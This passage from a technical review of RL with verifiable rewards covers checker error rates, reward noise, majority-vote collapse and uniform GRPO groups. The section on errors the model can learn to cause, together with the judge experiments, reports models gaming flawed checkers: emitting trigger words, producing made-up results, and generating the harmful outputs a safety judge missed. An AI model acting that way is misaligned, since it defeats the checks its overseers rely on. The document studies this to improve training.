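Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial noise, for two passes over the data. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But accuracy also depended on the type of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, at J = 0.3 the model reached 16.0% with mostly false negatives and 14.6% with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8% with a clean checker. One possible reason is the σ in the formula, because when accuracy is low, false positives increase the spread of the rewards more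 than false negatives do.

### How often real checkers err

Gupta and Joshi's survey covers 58 studies of checker errors. The table gives three sets of rates from the survey that can be used to calculate J. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The reward model's figures come from a different test set with artificially corrupted wrong answers.

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
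|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Much of this error depends on how the checker is configured. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

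**Unit tests** mostly err by accepting incorrect code, because a few tests cannot cover every case. In a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software, an automated search found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks. Tests written by language models can also reject correct code. In one set, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

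**Model judges** tend to accept too many responses, though the reward model in the table does the opposite. Some judges accept responses with no content. Such responses raised Llama-3-70B's average false-positive rate to 80.6%, and larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting them.

Nearly all these rates were measured on fixed collections of answers, but during training the checker scores answers from a model that keeps changing. One judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a stronger one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A single value of J measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the checker's accuracy on the questions where the model has most to learn.

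### Experiments with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with three tests each. The reward was the fraction of tests passed. In their main experiment, they inverted the test results of a whole group with probability *e*, drawing afresh each time. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so the expected advantage is

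$$(1-e)A - eA = (1-2e)A$$

With 20% noise, a correct answer whose advantage was +1.29 gets +0.77 on average. The signal vanishes at 50%.

Errors on individual answers did more damage than errors on whole groups. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 with individual rewards inverted and 0.891 with whole groups inverted, against 0.900 without noise. This can happen with 0/1 rewards when all eight answers in a group are wrong. Inverting the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from it. Inverting each reward separately with 10% probability gives a 57% chance of at least one false success, and a lone false success gets an advantage of +2.65.

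The correlation between the two kinds of error also affects how noisy the training signal is. Suppose one random draw per group decides whether all correct answers fail, and a separate draw decides whether all wrong ones pass, each with probability 10%. The group's advantages are then unchanged 81% of the time, change sign 1% of the time and are zero the other 18%. If a single draw decides both, they are unchanged 90% of the time and change sign 10% of the time. The error rates and the average signal are the same in both cases, but the signal is noisier in the second.

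The table compares these results with others. The figures for Lv and colleagues and for El Mansouri and colleagues are as Gupta and Joshi report them. The remaining rows come from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, and from Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

| Study | Model and task | Noise | Result |
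|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Python | 5–20% of groups | Within 1 point of 0.890 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Python | 30% of groups | 2.0 points lower |
| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | 20% or 50%, in one direction | Slower, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of questions | 72.0%, against 75.9% clean |
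| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 30% of questions | Collapse |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Several models | Single answers | 0.2 to 30.7 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Mathematics | All labels wrong | 8–10% worse than clean |

Plesner and colleagues' results are less certain than their title suggests. They evaluated on only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference at 20% noise runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points. Performance dropped substantially at noise levels of 40% and above. They also kept the penalty for badly formatted answers free of noise, so part of the signal remained intact at every noise level.

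### Why some studies tolerate 40% noise

The studies disagree partly because they define noise differently. Inverting the rewards on 40% of questions leaves J at 0.2 on average, which is enough for slow learning. It also rewards every wrong answer on those questions, so no single mistake is reinforced much. Zhu and Kang used wrong labels drawn from a model's own mistakes. Each label rewards one particular error, which the model may already be inclined to make, and rejects the correct answer. They also found that earlier data sets described as 100% wrong contained correct labels, which made RLVR look more robust to noise than it was.

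The results of these papers differ less than their titles suggest. Gupta and Joshi found that wrong labels lowered scores by 1.5 points at a rate of 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%, while Lv and colleagues found a 3.8-point drop with 40% inversion. Neither result suggests that errors are harmless or that a modest share of them ruins a run. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, real annotation mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12% on a task that turns questions into database queries.

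Training settings explain another part. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes and no clipping. Restoring clipping raised their noisy baseline by about 6 points. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B at 30% noise is harder to explain, because J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning rather than collapse at that value. Other model families may not tolerate noise as well as the Qwen models do.

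### Errors the model can learn to cause

The theory requires errors to be random because the model can change how often it triggers other kinds. Without false negatives, the average reward is p + s, where p is accuracy and *s* is the probability that an answer is wrong but passes. With random errors, s is f⁺(1 − p), where f⁺ is the false positive rate. This shrinks as accuracy grows, so the reward can rise only if accuracy does. If passing depends on a feature of the text that the model can produce at will, s can grow without any gain in accuracy, even while p falls.

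Egashira and colleagues built such errors into a checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained with 256 answers per step, four per question, for up to 500 steps. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

In one variant, the checker also accepted answers that were roughly right. By about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed, which put J near zero, and accuracy stalled. A later variant halved the accepted range by allowing errors on one side only. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to systematically over- or underestimate.

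In another variant, the checker passed any response containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the clean checker, 64.3% when the word was a harmless conversational opener, and 0.6% when it was a word associated with a poor way of solving the problem. In the last case, the model had learned the whole behavior that went with the word, including made-up results.

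Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a correct checker. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative. If it was positive, they usually led to a plateau, because the model could satisfy the checker and still reason properly. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage died out before they did harm. The initial error rate, and therefore the initial J, did not predict the outcome.

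Even extreme false negatives were much less harmful. One checker rejected every answer in English, which at first was almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and accuracy rose after a delay. A false negative only withholds a reward, so the model can find another way to earn it, unless the checker rejects everything on a topic.

Model judges can produce the same failures without anyone planting a trigger. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 by step 39 and ended at 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct answers, so the smaller judge's problem was more likely that it accepted wrong ones, though each result rests on a single run. Turning a judge's verdict into 0 or 1 may make the problem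 worse. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model trained with a safety judge's binary verdicts learned to produce more of the harmful responses the judge missed, but it learned to produce fewer when trained with the judge's probability instead.

Occasionally using a correct checker helps, within limits. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed when a correct checker was used every tenth step. Preventing collapse required using one every second step, and the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside sound reasoning.

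### A test of leaky unit tests

Ordinary unit tests have this kind of persistent error, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of such errors in an experiment whose main hypotheses and thresholds were preregistered. Two sets of runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with eight answers per group, 400 steps and five random seeds. One set used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, while the other used about 105 extra tests per task. Before training, 15.3% of sampled programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

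The leaky tests inflated training reward by 8.37 points. On 292 held-out tasks, however, the models trained with the stronger tests were only 0.20 points better, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75, inside the preregistered margin of 1.5. Some of the "false positives" were correct programs that the extra tests wrongly rejected. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives and judged 47.6% of them truly wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%. In two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

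The model did not seem to learn to exploit the leaks. The false-positive share of rewarded programs went from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, which is within the noise, and it did not grow in a continuation to 800 steps either. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In a group with both genuine and false passes, the two earn the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the false ones. Every pass was false in only about 12% of the groups with at least one pass.

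Zhang's results probably differ from Egashira and colleagues' because each leak in Zhang's runs was specific to one task. A trigger word earns reward on every question, so training on any question reinforces it, whereas a wrong program that passes one task's tests earns nothing on other tasks. Zhang's result is only limited reassurance, because the models were small and held-out MBPP accuracy rose by only 2.3 to 2.9 points in both sets of runs, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to reduce.

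### Rewards that carry no information

A reward drawn at random has a J of exactly 0, so the theory predicts no improvement. But in 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. In a review of the experiments and the debate about them, Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

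Three research groups disagree about why random rewards can improve a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause is clipping, which restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Random updates would then strengthen the model's existing tendencies, including a code-like style of reasoning that suits the problems. Wu and colleagues suspected that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues argued that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and they found gains in strong models outside the Qwen family.

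The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the question remains open. The reconstruction test is strong evidence that MATH-500 was a poor benchmark for this model, but it does not rule out the other mechanisms. Either way, a rise in accuracy on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward is informative. Comparing the run with one that uses random rewards is a better test.

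### Rewards from the model's own vote

Without answer keys, a model can be trained by majority vote. The most frequent answer in a group of samples counts as correct, so samples that match it earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Many of these rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose the true answer is 12 and eight samples give 7, 7, 3, 4, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The vote picks 7, so the two 7s wrongly earn 1 and the 12 wrongly earns 0, but the other five samples are wrong and correctly earn 0. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Majority-vote training on the unlabelled test questions themselves raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024.

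The gains do not last when the training set is large. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, voting matched or beat training with true answers on three benchmarks. Later, the vote-based reward kept rising while true accuracy fell. Tuning the settings only delayed the decline, and even the most stable version collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

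Their theory attributes both the rise and the fall to the same process. Each update makes the current majority answer more likely, and so more likely to win the next vote. If the majority answer stays the same, the model converges to giving it every time. This improves accuracy when that answer is right, but otherwise entrenches the error. In a related test that rewarded confidence instead of votes, training on 25 single problems changed whether the model's top answer was correct in only three cases.

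He and colleagues trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Each run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Training on 32 problems improved results on other benchmarks even when the problems were chosen so that nearly every initial vote was wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a small set leads the model to memorize isolated answers without changing its general behavior. In support, they report that the model moved more than twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32.

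### Why more problems can cause collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a more specific mechanism. Imagine *N* questions with two possible answers each. The log-odds of the first answer to question *i* are z_i = u_i + λv, where u_i belongs to that question alone and v is shared by all. The shared part could be a preference for a certain format or value, and λ is its strength. On average, training moves the log-odds at the rate

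$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

Here F is the push from voting on a single question, and ⟨F⟩ is its average over all questions. With three samples per vote, F = x(1 − x)(2x − 1), where x is the probability of the first answer.

The first term is the effect of each question's own training on the model's answer to it. It shrinks as N grows, because each question gets only 1/N of the training. The second term does not shrink, because every question's training pushes on the shared parameter. If different questions push toward different answers, the pushes nearly cancel, but sampling noise leaves a small bias toward one answer. This bias grows as long as most questions have no settled answer, which in this case means that x is between 21% and 79%. With more questions, the answers take longer to settle, so the bias has more time to grow. It can eventually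 flip the answers to the remaining questions, so that the model gives the same answer to every question.

Collapse sets in at a critical number of questions,

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F^{*}/F_0)}$$

where F₀ is the initial push, F* = 0.096 is its maximum, and the 2.6 comes from simulations. For λ = 0.1 and questions that start at 62% for their favorite answer, the formula gives about 510, and the simulated threshold was 536. Doubling λ cuts the number to about a quarter. If every question starts above 79%, this simple model predicts no collapse at any N.

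Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. A version in which no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed, and adding a shared parameter back made it collapse again. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in a small network, but the quantitative predictions were much weaker. Measurements of the initial network predicted the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and one configuration that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Nobody has yet measured the shared coupling in a large language model, so the theory explains why a threshold exists but not why He and colleagues found it between 128 and 512.

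### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues use this failure to choose models. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards agree with the true ones. They found that models that take longer to collapse under majority voting tend to gain more from ordinary RLVR. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, the measure predicted gains on AIME 2024 better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. Computing it took 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs with true answers.

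With the fastest settings, three of the seven models collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted beyond step 110. The measure clearly separates weak candidates from strong ones, but with so few models, it may not rank similar ones reliably. He and colleagues also say that it needs no correct answers. This is true of training, but finding the exact step of collapse does require them, because their definition compares the rewards with true ones.

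A small amount of outside checking may prevent the collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that accepts the majority answer only if it passes a formal proof check. One model averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks with this method and 35.56 with true rewards. In another study, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

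## When every sampled answer earns the same reward

Even with a perfect checker, a question provides no learning signal in GRPO if the sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect. Every reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0. Generating such a *uniform group* (called "degenerate" or "zero-variance" in many papers) takes as much compute as generating any other.

Suppose the G answers are independent and each is right with probability p. All of them are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so

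$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

When a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, all the sampled answers earn the same reward in 66% of groups of four, 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 16. At a 1% success rate, the figures are 96%, 92% and 85%, and a group needs at least 69 answers to be more likely than not to contain a correct one.

Putting a model's average accuracy into this formula underestimates the share of uniform groups when questions vary in difficulty. Suppose each group has four answers, and half of the questions have p = 0 while the other half have p = 0.5. All groups in the first half are uniform, as are 12.5% of those in the second, for 56% overall. If every question had p = 0.25, the average accuracy would be the same, but only 32% of groups would be uniform. The formula is convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality a spread in difficulty around a given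 average can only raise the share.

### Gradient starvation

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how common uniform groups are in practice. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with four answers per question, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. The log of one run covers 800 groups, four per step. Every answer was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in 14.5%, so 69% were uniform. If p were 0.25 for every question, which is close to the untrained model's accuracy, we would expect only 32% to be uniform.

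In a separate run with two answers per question, they estimated that 90% of groups were uniform, compared with the 56% predicted from average accuracy. The 90% estimate is probably too high. The published figures are consistent only if every measured success rate between 0 and 1 was exactly 0.5, which suggests that each rate came from two answers. In that case, 80% of the sampled groups were uniform, and some questions with a measured rate of 0 had a small chance of success.

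Their remedy is a fixed baseline, which they call the Sign advantage. A right answer gets +1 and a wrong one −1, whatever the other answers in the group earned. In an all-wrong group, training then makes every sampled answer less likely. This can help because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so a push against wrong answers raises the right ones on average. The average score vector of the wrong answers is −∇p/(1 − p), and all-wrong groups occur with probability (1 − p)^G. Together they contribute

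$$(1-p)^G \cdot \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = (1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p = \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}G$$

All-wrong groups therefore raise the chance that at least one of G answers succeeds. But the factor ∇p remains, so a question with p = 0 contributes nothing on average.

The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set, with the range over random seeds in brackets. The untrained model scored 25.5%. Each figure is the mean over seven seeds, except the fixed baseline with groups of eight, which has five.

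| Advantage | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, as in GRPO | 28.4% (26.5–30.6) | 81.7% (80.9–82.2) |
| Fixed baseline | 73.8% (64.6–90.1) | 85.8% (82.6–93.6) |

GRPO barely learned with groups of four but recovered almost completely with groups of eight, so comparing answers with the group mean is not inherently flawed. The fixed baseline still led by about four points on average, but a single seed at 93.6% raised its mean, and the lead in medians was 2.4 points.

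The average gradient does not explain the large gap at four answers. At p = 0.25, the expected update is 2∇p with the fixed baseline and 1.4∇p with GRPO, a moderate difference. A third scheme, which gives answers in uniform groups a weight of only ±1/4, has a smaller expected update than GRPO (1.0∇p) but reached 45.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the number of groups carrying any signal is what matters. The small batch may have made the lack of signal worse. If 69% of groups are uniform and a step has four independent groups, about 23% of steps contain no mixed group.

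The 25.5% comes from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. When Nie and colleagues instead sampled answers to 200 test questions with a limit of 512 tokens, the untrained model scored 81.4%, the GRPO model 85.3% and the fixed-baseline model 93.2%. They do not explain the difference between the two sets of scores. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, and the checker looked for a fixed marker before the final answer, so many of the answers marked wrong may have been unfinished or badly formatted solutions. If so, much of the 45-point gap reflects how quickly each method taught the model to finish its answers in the expected format, and the gap in mathematical ability is closer to eight points.

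The runs with groups of eight also used a shorter length limit and accumulated gradients over more answers, so group size was not the only change. On the harder MATH-500, the fixed baseline was ahead in one run with groups of four (36.8% against 31.8%) but behind over three seeds with groups of eight (29.3% against 32.3%). The fixed baseline did not improve Qwen3.5-2B. The study included no comparison with DAPO's resampling, the obvious alternative.

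### The Advantage Collapse Rate

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, turns the share of uniform groups into a monitoring measure. The *Advantage Collapse Rate* (ACR) of a batch of N groups is

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\sigma_j < \tau]$$

where σ_j is the standard deviation of the rewards in group j and τ is a tiny threshold, typically 10⁻⁶, that allows for rounding. With binary rewards, this is simply the fraction of uniform groups. Computing it costs nothing, since GRPO needs the standard deviations anyway. In GRPO runs on six Qwen2.5 models, with eight answers per question, the average rate ranged from 28% to 45%.

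The paper's experimenters averaged the ACR over the first 100 steps and compared it with final accuracy on MATH-500 in 245 set-ups, which combined five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. The correlation was −0.785, and the early ACR accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The fitted line is

$$\text{final accuracy (\%)} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \text{ACR}_{100}$$

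An early rate of 0.2 thus predicts about 45% and a rate of 0.6 about 34%.

Some of this correlation may only reflect model size, because the fit pools models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and small models tend to have more uniform groups and would score lower anyway. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had almost the same early ACR as the 0.5-billion one (0.73 and 0.72) but finished 18 points higher. When the experimenters varied only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, the relation reversed. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the early ACR from 0.46 to 0.05 but also lowered final accuracy from 63.5% to 54.0%. A low early ACR therefore does not show that a run will go well, though a high one is a good reason to look at the difficulty of the questions and the size of the groups.

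### Starting from almost no right answers

Uniform groups matter most when a model hardly ever succeeds at the start. Clay and colleagues tested the effect of the starting probability of success by adjusting it before reinforcement learning. The task was to produce one particular film quotation, and only the exact words earned a reward. Fine-tuning on a mixture that contained the quotation raised the model's chance of producing it, and fine-tuning against the quotation lowered that chance to about zero.

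| Model | Unmodified: before → after | Raised by fine-tuning: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |

Every model that started at 0% stayed there, including the largest. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned the task completely. Clay and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, but its success rate rose twentyfold, so it may just have needed a longer run.

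The experiment does not give a general threshold. On one AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with a 3.9% chance of success, slightly higher than Qwen2-7B's on the quotation, and reached only 10.2%. A low starting probability makes a stall likely, but the threshold seems to depend on the task and the model.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied more natural cases of low starting ability. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens of text, saved copies during training, and applied GRPO to each copy with 512 questions per batch and 32 answers per question. On the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. On copies saved from 10 billion tokens on, it matched the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

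The 18% is a best case, because the main results show the favorable random seeds. Some seeds failed to improve for copies with between 4 and 10 billion tokens of training, though the problem disappeared by 10 billion. In the example that Bansal and colleagues plot, a good and a bad seed have nearly identical training rewards. On held-out questions, the bad seed reached a reward of only 10%, all from a small bonus for correct formatting, and its pass@32 on GSM8K got worse.

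Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on harder questions modelled on the MATH data set. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the pretraining considerably increased the benefit. A model four times as large started higher but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Across these runs, a model's pass@k before reinforcement learning predicted its pass@k afterwards fairly well.

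### Are some questions unlearnable?

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, argue that many questions do not improve even after right answers appear, which uniform groups alone would not explain. They studied hard questions, defined as those the model initially got right less than 10% of the time. They called a question unlearnable if training produced at least one right answer but the final model still got it right in less than 10% of 32 attempts. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the hard questions were unlearnable in all three runs, 26% were learnable in all three, and 24% had at least one run without a single right answer.

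Chen and colleagues made every group of eight contain exactly one right answer, reusing old ones where necessary, but the unlearnable questions still lagged. Using groups of 64 or supervised training on right answers did not close the gap either. The right answers to these questions often contained incoherent reasoning, and their gradients had little in common with those from other questions. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to flawed internal representations that reinforcement learning cannot easily repair.

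In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the same model with 1,023 questions, five seeds and eight answers per question, though with a shorter length limit. Reward on the "unlearnable" questions did rise, by 4.2 percentage points per 100 steps, compared with 11.2 for the learnable ones.

The label is also unstable. The original rule excludes a question if any of the five runs found no right answer, and it selected 74 questions. Excluding a question only if all five runs found none selected 228 from the same candidates. Chakma and colleagues retested 218 questions that the original rule had excluded for lack of reward, and the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts. This is unsurprising, since a question with a true success rate of 3% has a 38% chance of yielding no right answer in 32 attempts. When they labelled the same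 questions twice, using eight answers per question each time, the expected overlap between the two sets was only 63%. They estimate that a 90% overlap would require 242 answers per question.

The gradient evidence also weakens but does not disappear. Hard questions supply fewer right answers to average over, so their gradients are noisier and less similar to one another. The gradients of easy questions were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those of unlearnable questions. This ratio fell to 1.5 when Chakma and colleagues used the same number of right answers for each question.

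Uniform groups seem to explain only part of the slow progress. The average unlearnable question contributed to 2.1 updates per run, compared with 3.1 for a learnable question and 5.3 for an easy one. But 22% of the unlearnable questions that Chakma and colleagues examined contributed at least as often as the average learnable question and still improved slowly. "Slow to learn" is a better description than "unlearnable", and the cause is still unknown.

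### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | How it restores a signal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larger groups | A rare success is more likely to appear | More answers per question |
| Resampling | Mixed groups replace uniform ones | Discarded answers |
| Fixed baseline | Uniform groups get nonzero advantages | No extra answers, but results vary more between seeds |
| Supervised warm-up | Success rates rise before reinforcement learning starts | Worked solutions, and sometimes other abilities |
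| Easier prompts | Some questions have mixed groups from the start | Finding suitable questions |
| Partial credit | Wrong answers can earn different rewards | Average reward no longer equals accuracy |

A larger group is more likely to be mixed, with both right and wrong answers, but if the total number of answers is fixed, larger groups don't put more right answers into mixed groups. At p = 0.1, 1,000 answers make 250 groups of four, of which about 86 are mixed, or 62 groups of 16, of which about 51 are mixed. Either way, about 100 answers are right, and nearly all of them fall in mixed groups. This may be why Bansal and colleagues found little lasting benefit from larger groups. They trained on questions that the model got right at most eight times in 64, and separately on easier ones, with either five or 64 answers per question. Both group sizes reached similar final accuracy, but groups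 of five needed less computation.

Batch size probably accounts for much of the difference between that result and Nie and colleagues' failure with four answers per question. If 90% of groups are uniform, a batch of 512 questions still has about 50 mixed groups, whereas a batch of four questions often has one or none.

**Resampling** is the approach in *DAPO*, which calls it dynamic sampling. The system generates answers to more questions than it needs, discards the uniform groups, and continues until the batch is full. If 69% of groups are uniform, it must generate about 3.2 groups for each one it uses. *DAPO* nevertheless reports reaching the same performance sooner. In a system that waits for the longest answers before each update, extra short answers add little time.

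Keeping the same question until its answers differ would require much more sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of answers as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. DAPO moves on to other questions instead, although the paper presents this formula as describing DAPO's method. The paper also correctly warns that studies using dynamic sampling usually report learning steps, while the number of sampling steps can be several times as large.

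The evidence for resampling is mixed. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.6 with resampling and 71.2 with plain GRPO, a difference too small to mean much. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that resampling concentrates training on questions of medium difficulty, because very hard and very easy ones are usually filtered out. Plain GRPO has the same bias, though, since groups with uniform rewards contribute nothing even when they are kept. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes sampling more answers to the harder questions instead.

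Other methods try to avoid the waste. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a system that samples answers in stages and stops once one is correct. If none is, the system inserts a correct answer from earlier in training, if it has one. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates each question's difficulty before generating any answers and keeps the questions of intermediate difficulty. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) uses a similar idea and reports generating 29.6% fewer answers than dynamic sampling in a mathematics run.

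**A fixed baseline** needs no extra answers. The method proposed alongside the ACR works similarly. It adds imaginary rewards to a uniform group before computing the mean and standard deviation, so that all-wrong groups get negative advantages and all-right groups get positive ones. Its reported gains over GRPO are four to six points, but the GRPO runs were weak. GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 86.3% to 65.3%, and the new method reached only 69.7%.

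**Supervised warm-up** raises the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says that DeepSeek-R1, unlike DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was first fine-tuned on thousands of long worked solutions to avoid an unstable start. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of models that search for information, found that about half of the papers it covers use such a warm-up. Those papers report steadier early training and faster learning, but the survey describes the right amount of warm-up as an open question.

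In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning alone left them about the same. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, whereas both rose when reinforcement learning started directly from the pretrained model.

If a model fails because of formatting, a more lenient checker may fix the problem. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that many base models cannot reliably put their answer in a box at the start of training. A strict format rule then penalizes correct solutions, and in some runs the model learned the format without ever learning to solve the problems.

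**Easier prompts** help when the success rate on the target task is zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied a graph-search task that the base model never solved. Denser rewards, better assignment of credit to individual steps and incentives for diversity all failed. Adding easier instances of the same task worked because the model could learn those and build on them. The method still requires some success on the easy instances, and the paper tested it only on graph search.

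### Partial credit

Giving different rewards to different wrong answers reduces the number of uniform groups and can guide a model toward answers it rarely produces. On the AIME problem where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stalled at 10.2%, Clay and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for reaching any of five intermediate results, and its success rate rose to 92.2%. This reward gave more guidance than usual because they knew the problem's solution and designed the reward for that problem alone. It did not help a model whose chance of success they had first pushed to zero. That model's average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it produced no right answers.

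The basic objection to partial credit is that models with different accuracy can earn the same average reward. Suppose a prompt sets three requirements and the reward is the fraction met. A model that always meets exactly two earns an average of 0.67, with an accuracy of 0% because it never meets all three. A model that meets all three half of the time and only one otherwise also averages 0.67, but its accuracy is 50%.

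In programming, partial credit usually means the fraction of tests passed. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 7,400 programming problems, with 32 problems per batch, ten responses to each and up to four attempts per response. With a binary reward, 60% to 70% of groups were uniform. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed produced far fewer uniform groups, but the resulting model solved 29.4% of problems from the contest site Codeforces, compared with 31.6% for the model trained with the binary reward.

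Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large number of easy tests. On 53% of their training problems, the untrained model's programs already passed more than 90% of the tests at least 80% of the time. If a problem has 18 easy tests and two hard ones, a program that passes only the easy tests earns 0.9, while one that passes both hard tests but fails four easy ones earns 0.8. The first program earns more, even though the second may be closer to a full solution. Their own reward gives less weight to tests that most programs pass and to tests that are similar in difficulty to many others.

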